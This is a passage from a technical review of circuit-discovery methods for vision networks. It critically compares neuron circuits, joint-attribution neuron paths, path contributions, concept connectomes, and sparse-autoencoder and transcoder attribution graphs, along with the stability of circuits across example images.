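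The circuits clearly contain important neurons, but this doesn't show that the links helped to find them. Every circuit starts from a neuron that responds unusually strongly to the query, while randomly chosen neurons mostly have little to do with the query. A better comparison would be to silence neurons that respond just as strongly but that the program left out of the circuit.

The researchers also loosened the sensitivity threshold, which adds links and neurons, and found that the logit drop stayed largely the same. They suggest that only a small part of the network is active for any one image and the rest is redundant. It's also possible that the root neurons cause most of the drop, since the choice of roots doesn't depend on this threshold.

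Kwon and colleagues conclude that their circuits are faithful, but the definition used by Żukowska and colleagues requires running a circuit on its own, which this experiment doesn't do. Removing a few neurons outside the circuit is a much weaker test, because most of the network is still running. The results show that the circuits are important for the output, but not that they are enough to produce it.

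One experiment does test the links, in the last block of ResNet-50. The researchers removed links from most to least sensitive, then started with no links and added them in the same order. Performance fell as they removed the top links and recovered as they added them back. Ranking the links by cross-layer attribution instead gave slightly steeper curves, so the top links in that ranking mattered slightly more.

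This is surprising, because cross-layer attribution estimates effects that Kwon and colleagues measure directly. The reason may be that the sensitivity score is a share of a neuron's total effect on the next layer. Suppose silencing a weak neuron lowers the next layer's activations by a total of 1, with 0.6 of that in one target. That link scores 0.6. If silencing a strong neuron lowers them by a total of 40, spread evenly over 20 targets, each target drops by 2, but each link scores only 0.05. Ranking links from different neurons by this score can therefore put a trivial link ahead of an important one. Kwon and colleagues point to a different advantage of their method, its ability to separate the concepts in an image.

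### Plausible links and a misclassified dog

In a study with 33 participants, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the query, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for representing what several images have in common. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than Visual Concept Connectome, which links learned directions instead of neurons. But the diagrams represent each neuron with images that strongly activate it, and the semantic test selects neurons that share such images, so participants were likely to see similar pictures side by side whether or not the network relies on the connection.

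Kwon and colleagues also used their method to investigate a mistake by ResNet-50, which had classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They extracted the circuits in the last block, then zeroed or doubled the neurons in each one and recorded the logit for "schipperke". Among the zeroed circuits, one associated with soccer balls raised this logit the most, and among the doubled circuits, one associated with schipperkes did.

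This gives an engineer a specific cause to investigate and some causal evidence for it. However, the example covers only one image, and the researchers report changes in the logit without saying whether the network's answer changed. Because they used only the last block, the example doesn't show how the soccer-ball evidence arose in earlier layers.

### One neuron in every layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for the chain of neurons, one per layer, with the most combined influence on the model's answer. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, and ViT-Base has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers.

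Wang and colleagues first tried scoring neurons one at a time. They raised a single neuron from zero to its normal value in small steps and summed the gradients of the correct class's probability over those steps. This sum approximates an integral that Khakzar and colleagues had used for convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues applied the method to two transformers with almost identical architectures, one pretrained on labelled images and the other, a masked autoencoder (MAE), without labels. The highest-scoring neurons were distributed across the layers in almost opposite ways in the two models.

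Wang and colleagues argue that a list like this can't describe how information moves through a model, since every layer should contain at least one significant neuron to pass it on. That seems too strong for a transformer, where the residual stream can carry information past an MLP block without any neuron in that block changing it.

Their alternative is the joint attribution score:

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

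Here $\bar w_n$ is the normal activation of the chosen neuron in layer $n$, and $F$ is the probability of the correct class when the $N$ chosen neurons have the values in brackets. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations of these neurons rise together from zero to their normal values. The program approximates the integral with 20 steps.

The search scores every neuron in the first layer and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then scores each neuron in the second layer together with the one it kept, keeps the best, and continues this way to the last layer.

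### Scoring neurons together

Suppose two neurons with activations $a = b = 1$ are redundant, so that the output is $\min(1, a + b)$. While $b$ is 1, the output stays at 1 for any $a \ge 0$, and the same is true with $a$ and $b$ swapped. The gradient is therefore zero, and scoring the neurons one at a time gives each a zero, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

If both neurons rise together, the output reaches 1 when they are at half strength. Up to that point, each neuron has a gradient of 1. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its integrated gradient gives 0.5, and the two products add up to 1, which is how much the output drops when both neurons are removed.

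Scoring neurons one at a time can also count the same effect twice. Suppose the output is $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Removing either neuron lowers the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2, but removing both also lowers the output by only 1. Scoring the neurons as both activations rise together from 0 to 1 gives each a score of 0.5, for a total of 1.

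The joint attribution score differs from this calculation because it multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the chosen neurons. In the backup example, it gives 2 instead of 1. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of the probability the neurons account for. For the largest model, ViT-L-32, the average score is 1.0086, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

The extra terms can also raise the score when the wrong neurons are added. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 and a constant gradient of 0.3 scores 0.3 alone. Adding a neuron with an activation of 5 and no effect on the output raises the score to $(1 + 5) \times 0.3 = 1.8$.

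For circuit discovery, a bigger problem is that the formula sets the value of every chosen neuron directly. If the neuron in layer 3 drives the one in layer 4, that influence has no effect on the score, because the formula has already fixed the layer 4 neuron's value. The score measures only the neurons' joint effect on the answer, so the highest-scoring "path" could consist of neurons with no connection between them. Żukowska and colleagues call the method node-based, which is accurate for this method.

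### Zeroing and doubling the paths

Wang and colleagues tested the paths by intervention on ImageNet. They compared them with the most active neuron in each layer and with "influence patterns", a method from language models that multiplies the gradients from each neuron in a chain to the next. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons and intervention | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
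|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active, zeroed | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Influence pattern, zeroed | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Joint score, zeroed | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Joint score, doubled | +2.04 | +3.06 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

A path in ViT-B-16 contains only 12 of 36,864 MLP neurons, so a loss of 2.4 points is substantial, and the loss of 26.5 points in the masked autoencoder is remarkable. The gains from doubling are of limited use for classifying new images, because the search needs each image's correct label to choose the neurons.

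The comparison also doesn't show that joint scoring is responsible for the result. To show that, the table would need to include the neuron in each layer that scores highest when neurons are scored one at a time. Wang and colleagues' influence-pattern formula ends at the last neuron in the chain and ignores the class score, so it is no surprise that its neurons affect accuracy less.

Images of the same class often shared path neurons. In most layers of ViT-B-16, a few neurons appeared far more often than the rest. Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared in each class's paths, then compared classes by these counts. In their examples, classes with similar meanings had similar counts. This suggests the paths reflect the content of an image as well as quirks of the individual photograph.

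They also used the paths for pruning. For each class, they found the neurons that occurred most often in the paths of 40 images, then tested the pruned model on ten others. When they kept five neurons in each of the 12 layers and zeroed all other MLP neurons, accuracy was 54.1%. Choosing the neurons by activation, a much simpler ranking, gave 53.2%, so the joint score was hardly better.

Because the set of neurons depends on the class, and the test uses only images of that class, the pruning reveals information about the correct answer. The class subnetworks of Hu and colleagues had the same weakness. In the test by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was highest with five neurons per layer and declined as more were kept. They take this as evidence that most neurons are redundant or even harmful, but accuracy could also have declined because the pruning reveals less about the class when more neurons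 are kept.

### Dividing the output among paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score the links as well as the neurons. Their method gradually turns a baseline image, such as a black square, into the real one. The chain rule divides the resulting change in the output among all the paths from pixels to output. The contribution of one path is

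$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_{i_L}}{\partial A_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_{i_1}}{\partial A_{i_0}}\, \frac{\partial A_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

where $A_{i_l}$ is the activation of the path's neuron in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ runs from the baseline to the real image. Each fraction except the last is the gradient across one link, so a single dead link makes the product zero. The contributions of all paths add up to the total change in the output, and those of the paths through one neuron add up to that neuron's contribution.

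This reveals paths that cancel. In a toy network from the paper, the output is $d = a + b - ab$. Inputs $a$ and $b$ each have a direct path to $d$ and another through a neuron $c$, which computes the product $ab$. When $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the direct path from $a$ contributes 1 and its path through $c$ contributes −1, so $a$ appears to do nothing, although both of its paths are active. The corresponding paths from $b$ contribute 2 and −1. The four contributions add up to the output, 1.

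Removing one path at a time gives a different total. The product becomes zero if either of its inputs is removed, so each path through $c$ is assigned the product's full effect of −2. The four effects add up to −1, even though the output is 1.

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a network trained to read handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because the large positive and negative contributions of its 16,384 paths to that output nearly cancelled. Across all the neurons in that layer, the ratio of total to net contributions was about three times as high for paths as for single links. This held in three networks trained from different random starting points. A neuron, or even a link, can therefore look unimportant because its effects along different paths cancel.

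They tested these contributions by replacing all of the neuron's positive paths with their baseline values. The output changed by about as much as the contributions predicted, and the same was true for the negative paths. This is better support than most path measures have, though the test used a small network.

Liu and colleagues worked with attention heads instead of single neurons in ViT-B/16, a full-sized vision model. At each of two chosen blocks, a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or bypasses them in the residual stream. For 50 photographs of pill bottles, paths that used a head in both the first and the fifth block made positive and negative contributions of similar size, so their net contribution was small. Patterns of interaction between heads also changed sign from one photograph to another. When the chosen blocks were 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths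 that bypassed the heads in both. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what these patterns mean.

A small convolutional model of the mouse retina has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so only 256 channel paths lead to each output cell, few enough to examine them all. At one moment of strong firing, three of these paths alone reproduced a cell's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark it responds to, with a correlation of 0.95.

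In the digit network, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the links or nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. Paths give the sparsest description by share, but not by count. The network has about 1.6 billion paths from pixels to output, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. Researchers couldn't read that many paths one by one and would have to group them before using them to explain the network.

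### Early choices in a layer-by-layer search

The search for influential neuron paths never revises a choice. It discards a layer 3 neuron that matters only in combination with one in layer 9, because it makes that choice before reaching layer 9. *Granular Concept Circuits* can follow many branches at once, but it drops a branch as soon as one link fails either test, even if the links after it might be important.

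Liu and colleagues measured how badly layer-by-layer choices can do at finding the strongest paths by their own score. To include all the strongest paths, they had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested when they chose the strongest links in each layer, and about 10,000 times as many when they chose the strongest neurons.

They avoid this with an exact search. For each partial path, the program calculates an upper limit on what any completion could contribute. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit, and accepts a complete path once its contribution is at least as high as every remaining limit. On a laptop, this found the 100,000 strongest of about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths in a 12-layer digit network in 11 minutes. The method has no guaranteed running time, and memory becomes a problem in wide networks. It also requires a score built from products of gradients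 along links, so it wouldn't work for the joint attribution score.

### Backup neurons

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a small digit classifier, first singly and then in pairs. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing another lowered it by 44.5. Removing a pair did more damage than the sum of the two separate effects, which suggests that some units held redundant information.

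Kwon and colleagues silence one neuron at a time because $N$ neurons can be silenced in $2^N$ combinations. The Shapley value, which Khakzar and colleagues discuss, averages a neuron's effect over all combinations of the other neurons in its layer. It would give each of the two backup neurons in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example a score of 0.5, but calculating it exactly for a large layer takes too much computation. Backup neurons are less of a problem within a single convolution, because each input adds its own term to the sum. But they can hide a link when the signal saturates on the way to the target, for instance inside a residual block.

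*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that later layers in language models can also compensate for removed components. If the same happens in vision models, it would mainly affect experiments that remove whole circuits and measure the final output, because the sensitivity score measures effects only one layer ahead.

Joint scoring can detect backups in principle, as the $\min(1, a+b)$ example shows. But Wang and colleagues take only one neuron from each layer, so two neurons in the same layer that back each other up can never both be in the path.

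### Attention between the neurons

In transformers, both *Granular Concept Circuits* and the influential-path method select only hidden units of MLP blocks. Suppose silencing a feather unit in one block lowers the response of a bird unit at a different image patch in the next block. Only an attention head can have carried the signal between the patches, but the circuit would leave out the head and include only the two units and the strength of their link.

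The link also runs only from one block to the next, although a block several layers later can read the unit's output directly from the residual stream. Kwon and colleagues measure only the next block's units, so their program can miss this connection if none of those units responds strongly.

Wang and colleagues list extending their analysis to the whole transformer block as future work. Path contributions can already include attention, as the ViT-B/16 experiment shows, but so far only for whole heads. Tracing single neurons through a large transformer would require gradients between every pair of neurons in successive layers. Liu and colleagues put the memory needed for one such set at 2.5 terabytes in GPT-2 small, a language model that is small by current standards.

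## Linking learned concepts and features across layers

The neuron circuits described so far can only contain what single neurons represent. If a network spreads the concept "graffiti" over forty neurons that also represent other things, a neuron circuit lists all forty, while a learned direction can represent graffiti as one node.

The drawback is that this puts a second model between the researcher and the network. The directions it finds depend on the choice of training images, how many directions it may learn and how many it may use at once. Some ambiguity remains whatever the choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, points out that a model trained only to rebuild activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every tricycle in the training images had a red seat, "tricycle" and "red seat" could end up as one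 direction even if the network represented them separately.

### A map of clustered concepts

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, group similar image regions into concepts and then estimate how the concepts in one layer affect those in a later one. A connectome covers one class, such as tow trucks, and uses 50 images of it. The program builds it in three steps:

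1. It divides each image into regions, starting at the highest chosen layer. Positions with similar activations form a region, and the program then divides each region again using the activations of the layer below. Lower layers therefore get smaller regions, as they should, because their neurons respond to smaller parts of the image.
2. For each layer, it blanks out everything outside a region, runs the result through the network up to that layer, and averages the activations over all positions. It clusters these averages across the 50 images, starting with 25 clusters and dropping the small ones. Each remaining cluster is a concept, represented by its centre.
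3. It scores the link from each lower concept to each higher one.

For the third step, the program trains a linear classifier to separate the lower concept's regions from random images. The direction $v_j$ in which the classifier's output rises fastest represents the lower concept in layer $j$. The score then measures whether moving the activations in this direction brings the higher layer closer to the centre $q_l$ of the higher concept:

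$$S(x) = -\,\nabla_{z}\,\lVert f_l(z) - q_l \rVert_2 \cdot v_j, \qquad e = \frac{\text{number of regions with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of regions}}$$

Here $x$ is a region belonging to the higher concept, $z$ is its activation in layer $j$, and $f_l(z)$ is the resulting activation in layer $l$. Kowal and colleagues print the first formula without the minus sign, but they explain that a positive score means moving closer, which requires the sign.

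Suppose the lower concept is "wheel" and the higher one is "wheel on the road", with 40 regions. If a small step towards "wheel" brings 34 of them closer to the higher concept, the link scores 34/40, or 0.85. A direction with no consistent effect would score about 0.5. The program repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and uses a t-test to discard links whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

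This score measures how often a lower concept helps, but not how much. A concept that helps every region slightly scores 1, while one that greatly helps 60% of them scores 0.6. A score near 0 means that the lower concept pushes nearly every region away from the higher one, not that the connection is weak. Kowal and colleagues nevertheless treat the score as the strength of a connection. The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* reports average scores of 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 for the first three of the four layers studied in ResNet-50. These averages might reflect a mix of helpful and inhibitory links rather than many weak ones.

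Kowal and colleagues compared three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG16 and MobileNetV3) with two transformers (ViT-B and MViT) on 50 ImageNet classes. All five used more concepts in early layers than in late ones, and ended with about two per class, typically the object and its background. In the convolutional networks, the number of connections per concept fell steadily with depth, whereas in the transformers it stayed about the same until the last layer. The transformers' last-layer scores also varied more, which the researchers take as a sign that these models better distinguish useful concepts from less useful ones.

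They tested the concepts and the links separately. Subtracting a randomly chosen concept from the activations in each of four layers lowered accuracy faster than subtracting random directions, so the network uses these directions. As evidence for the links, they found that concepts with strong paths to the class also tended to have regions with high scores for that class. But they added up the class scores of a concept's regions instead of averaging them, so a concept could get a high total just by having many regions. They didn't cut a link and measure the effect.

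These concepts also don't correspond to identifiable parts of the network. A cluster centre summarises activations, and no component of the network computes it. The method represents a concept by a cluster centre when it is the target of a link, but by a classifier's direction when it is the source. In a chain from "wheel" to "wheel on the road" to "tow truck", the two links therefore define the middle concept differently, so two strong links don't establish that anything passes along the whole chain.

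The maps may still suggest explanations. When ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, most image regions were closer to concepts in the rickshaw connectome. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. Removing the hood concept and checking whether the answer changed would have tested whether the hood caused the mistake.

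### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

Sparse autoencoders give directions a more definite connection to the network, because the features and a leftover term add up exactly to the original activation. In the common TopK version, an encoder gives every feature in a large dictionary a score and sets all but the $k$ highest to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features:

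$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b + \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $z$ lists the feature activations, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error. For a photograph of an apple, the decoder might add 2 times a "green" direction and 1.5 times a "round" one. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make $\epsilon$ small. It does not require the features to make sense to people, though many do.

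*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, whose curve circuits the Distill team had analyzed by hand. The autoencoders found features that closely matched the known curve detectors and others that filled several of the gaps between their orientations. They also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Two of the resulting features each responded to one orientation, and a third still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature shrank and the other two grew. Whether InceptionV1 seems to have a double-curve feature therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

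Gorton presented these results as examples rather than a systematic study and didn't link the features into circuits. The autoencoder for the curve layer covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, because Gorton assumed that each feature stays within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches, so the autoencoder probably missed some.

### A vision transformer reduced to features and links

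In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues built circuits from such features in three vision transformers: an ordinary ImageNet classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and accepted it only if it explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

Before linking the features, the researchers labelled about 6,600 of them by hand. In a blind comparison that included 16 outside participants, people found that in every layer features were easier to interpret than neurons. Early features respond to patterns within single patches. One detects L-shaped corners but misses a corner that falls across two patches. Later features respond to things such as an animal's forehead, regardless of species.

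A full graph would have a node for every feature at every patch, far too many to read. Kim and colleagues therefore average each feature over all positions. They also skip the attention heads and MLP blocks, so each link runs from a feature in one layer's residual stream to a feature in the next. They score the link from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

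where $m$ is the class logit minus the average logit over all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose "round fruit" has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If each unit of it raises "Granny Smith" by 0.5, and each unit of "Granny Smith" raises the logit by 0.4, the link scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4.

The links are approximations because the program never performs the intervention behind the score. The score estimates how much the logit would fall if $u$ returned to its median and the change reached the logit only through $d$.

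To select a circuit, the program takes the $k$ features in the last layer with the largest estimated effect on the class. It then takes the $k$ features in the layer before with the highest total link scores to those already chosen, and repeats this step back to the first layer. Calculating the links separately for each position would take hundreds of times as many backward passes, so the researchers calculate the sum over positions directly, which takes a few seconds per image. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, partly because of attention and layer normalisation, so the researchers extended LibraGrad, a method that removes or rescales parts of the backward pass, to work with autoencoder features.

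### How good the circuits are

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. They measured faithfulness as the share of the logit that the circuit preserves. For what they call causality, they ablated the selected features in one layer and measured the average fractional drop in the selected features of later layers. The appendix to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds a comparison with cross-layer attribution, which the team reimplemented because Rajaram and colleagues hadn't released their code. All figures are percentages:

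| Nodes and selection | Faithfulness: classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP | Causality: classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| Features, by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| Features, by links | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| Features, by links, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
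| Neurons, by links, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | – | – | – |
| Features, by cross-layer attribution | 56.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 55.1 |

Replacing neurons with features greatly improved faithfulness in all three models. Selecting features by their links to nodes already in the circuit also helped, but much less than correcting the gradients. In CLIP, this selection added 1.5 points, compared with 30.1 from the correction.

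Cross-layer attribution had much lower faithfulness but equal or slightly higher causality. Because it doesn't take the model's final output into account, it can find a tightly connected group that has little to do with the class. A circuit that preserves the output well isn't necessarily the one whose parts influence one another most.

These scores are areas under a curve, which combine results for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them. They don't describe the small circuits drawn in the paper, which have three features per layer. The paper's third measure is how much of the logit disappears when the circuit's features are ablated. The best circuits scored above 99% on it, but random ones also scored 78 to 90%, which shows that such an average can reveal little.

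The tests also keep or ablate whole features, never single links. The causality score does measure influence between layers, but it combines every route between two groups of nodes, so it can't confirm that individual arrows in a diagram are correct.

### Apples, curves and freight cars

The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple starts with features for green in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

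As in Kwon and colleagues' ResNet-50 circuits, many of these links may involve little computation, because "green" in one layer carries over to the next. To check this, Kim and colleagues took each feature in the circuit and found the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction. That feature was always in the circuit too. In all but three pairs of neighbouring layers, the strongest links also connected the most similar features.

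In one exception, between layers 3 and 4, two features had similar link scores to the same target. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the target's direction (1 would mean identical), and the sum of their directions had a similarity of 0.62. This suggests that the network combines the two features to make the target. The same program can trace internal features if the activation of a chosen feature replaces the class logit. For a curve detector in layer 3, it found colour contrasts feeding a line detector, and lines feeding curves, much as in InceptionV1.

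The team's most practical result came from ablating shortcut features. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the freight car circuit contained a graffiti feature alongside features for containers and wheels. The team examined this class and six others with known shortcuts, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. For each class, they traced the circuit of one image, picked out the misleading feature by hand, and ablated it.

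They then tested how well the model distinguished images of the class from images that contained only the misleading feature. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). SpuFix, which analyses all the training images in a class, reached 0.917, so coming this close with one image and one feature per class is impressive. The intervention also confirms that the model relied on these features. It is weaker evidence for the links, because all seven features are in layer 9, near the output, and simply ranking that layer's features by their effect on the class might have found them too.

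### Transcoders

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures attention and MLP blocks only indirectly, through gradients. A transcoder models an MLP block's computation directly. It takes the same input as the block and learns to predict the block's output as a sum of a few features, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a single activation. Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder gives a substitute model with readable features in place of neurons.

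The link between two transcoder features has a simple form, because both read from and write to the residual stream:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,\big(f^{\,s}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{\,t}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $f^{\,s}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the stream, and $f^{\,t}_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the target responds to. The product in brackets is the same for every image, like a kernel in a convolutional network. The formula covers the direct route within one position. It treats layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling and leaves out routes through attention, which need further terms.

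*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a red face with flames. Each layer's transcoder had 49,152 features, of which 1,024 could be active at each position. Replacing all 12 MLP blocks in CLIP with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons from 74.3% to 72.9%, and the modified model gave the same top answer as the original 90.2% of the time.

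For each of 3,000 icons, the researchers traced positive links backwards from the answer, which gave circuits averaging 162 features. Early layers mostly contained colours and simple shapes, and the share of objects and abstract ideas grew with depth. When an icon contained a written word, CLIP used a distinct route that ended in features for text. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The difference is consistent with known typographic attacks on CLIP.

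The labels on individual nodes should be read with some caution, because they always fit the icon, even if the feature detects something else. A language model listed what each icon shows. For each icon, the program removed the words that didn't apply to it, then labelled each feature with the remaining words that correlated best with the feature's activation.

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added noise to the most important features in them. At the highest noise level, this typically cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4 to 30, depending on how many features they disturbed. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of features are inactive on a typical image, and they matched the control features only by number, so the comparison probably makes the circuit look more special than it is.

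In their other, more demanding experiment, they kept only the circuit and disrupted everything else with noise. The circuit alone did no better than a random one of the same size, so it is far from sufficient. They then restored outside features, starting with the most active. With 3% restored, the logit recovered to about half its normal value, and with 4% restored, it recovered to 98%. The circuit is still necessary, because restoring all the other features didn't help when the circuit's own features stayed disrupted.

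The paper leaves unclear what the 4% is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of all the transcoder features outside the circuit, it is about 23,600 features, or roughly four-fifths of the number active on a typical image. If it is a fraction of only the active ones, it is about 1,200. Either way, the circuit needs many times as many outside features as it contains to produce the answer.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders that predict each MLP block's output from features in that layer and all earlier ones. In two CLIP models, they explained 85% to 95% of the variation in MLP outputs on average, with the largest errors in the middle layers. These errors can build up when several blocks are replaced in a row, and replacement worked best in late layers or for the class token alone. Contributions from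 only four of the 12 layers were enough to recover the original accuracy, but this result doesn't identify which features within those layers matter.

Researchers have also applied these diagrams of linked features, which they call attribution graphs, to other models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces them in models that answer questions about pictures. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators and offers some evidence that the links are useful. In tests of changing the colour a generator habitually gives an object, sets of features chosen using the graph succeeded more often than sets that were merely active together, and they destroyed the object less often. In one generator, however, the sets chosen using the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

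### What the substitute leaves out

Kim and colleagues allow up to 15% of the variation to go unexplained, which is generous if that part contains something important. Their graphs include the reconstruction error as a node that keeps the total correct but can't be interpreted. In the Granny Smith circuit, the error seems to play a significant role between layers 0 and 1 and again between layers 8 and 9, where the apple feature first appears, so the explanation is incomplete at that point.

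Another common solution is to calculate the error once and add it back unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for a language model, so the model with autoencoders inserted gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Adding the error back guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features are good. The fixed error may also still contain information about the original input after a researcher ablates the features that represent that information.

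Training the dictionary again can produce different features. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that autoencoders' interpretability can vary between runs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how this affects the links in small language models. When Li transferred a graph from one training run to another, much of it was lost, and the lost part lay on features just below the TopK cutoff. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from small differences in ranking. Kim and colleagues and Ding and colleagues each used one dictionary per layer, so nobody knows how much their circuits would change with a different dictionary.

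The same cutoff causes problems for gradient links within one dictionary. A gradient describes how the currently active features would change, but an intervention can push an inactive feature above the cutoff or an active one below it. Li found that in five pairs of autoencoders, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In the pair studied most closely, the median error of the predicted change was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

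Applying the cutoff again after predicting the new scores reduced this error to 0.121. Yet when Li put the predicted features back into the model, the improved predictions forecast its output on a grammar task less accurately than the ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues and Ding and colleagues also use TopK with gradients, so their links could have similar errors. The effect may be smaller for Ding and colleagues, who allow 1,024 active features per position, compared with 16 in Li's main pair. Allowing more features lowers the cutoff, so a feature near it probably contributes less.

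Even a perfectly measured link might exist only in the substitute, because a transcoder is trained to match the MLP block's output, not to compute it in the same way. The problem is clearest in cross-layer transcoders, which can predict the output of layer 9 directly from a feature in layer 3 even if the original network computes it in several steps through the intermediate layers. In some cases, Chatzoudis and colleagues' substitutes classified images more accurately than CLIP did, which is a warning sign in models that are supposed to explain how CLIP works.

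These methods also leave out part of how attention works. Yang and colleagues freeze the attention weights at their values for the given input before calculating links. Their graph can show how a feature at one patch affects another patch through a head, but not why the head attended to the first patch. Kim and colleagues average over patches, so their circuits don't show effects between patches.

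## Whether a circuit survives a change of example images

Apart from hand reading, nearly every method described so far defines its target by a set of example images. A program given 50 photographs of crocodiles searches for the parts of the network that drive its response to those photographs. If most of the crocodiles are lying on a riverbank, neurons that respond to mud will score well, along with neurons that respond to teeth and scales. Anani and colleagues point out that a circuit found from crocodiles on land may perform poorly on crocodiles in water.

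Even a small change to the set of example images can alter the circuit, because most programs average each neuron's scores over the images and keep the neurons above a cutoff. Suppose the last place in a circuit goes to a mud neuron that averages 0.51 over 50 images, while a wet-skin neuron averages 0.50 and is left out. Replacing one image on which the mud neuron scored 1.5 with one on which it scores 0 lowers its average to 0.48. If the wet-skin neuron's average stays at 0.50, the wet-skin neuron takes the last place instead.

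Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this problem in language models. They drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each. On average, two of the circuits had an overlap of 0.561 (shared edges divided by all the edges in either), below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Gradient estimates caused some of the variation, but an edge's effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly.

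### Deleting images at random

Anani and colleagues' method, Certified Circuits, wraps around an existing discovery method. It deletes each example image with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the discovery method on the images that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. If $p_u$ is the probability that a run selects component $u$, the rule is

$$u \text{ is } \begin{cases} \text{in} & \text{if } p_u > \tau \\ \text{out} & \text{if } 1 - p_u > \tau \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

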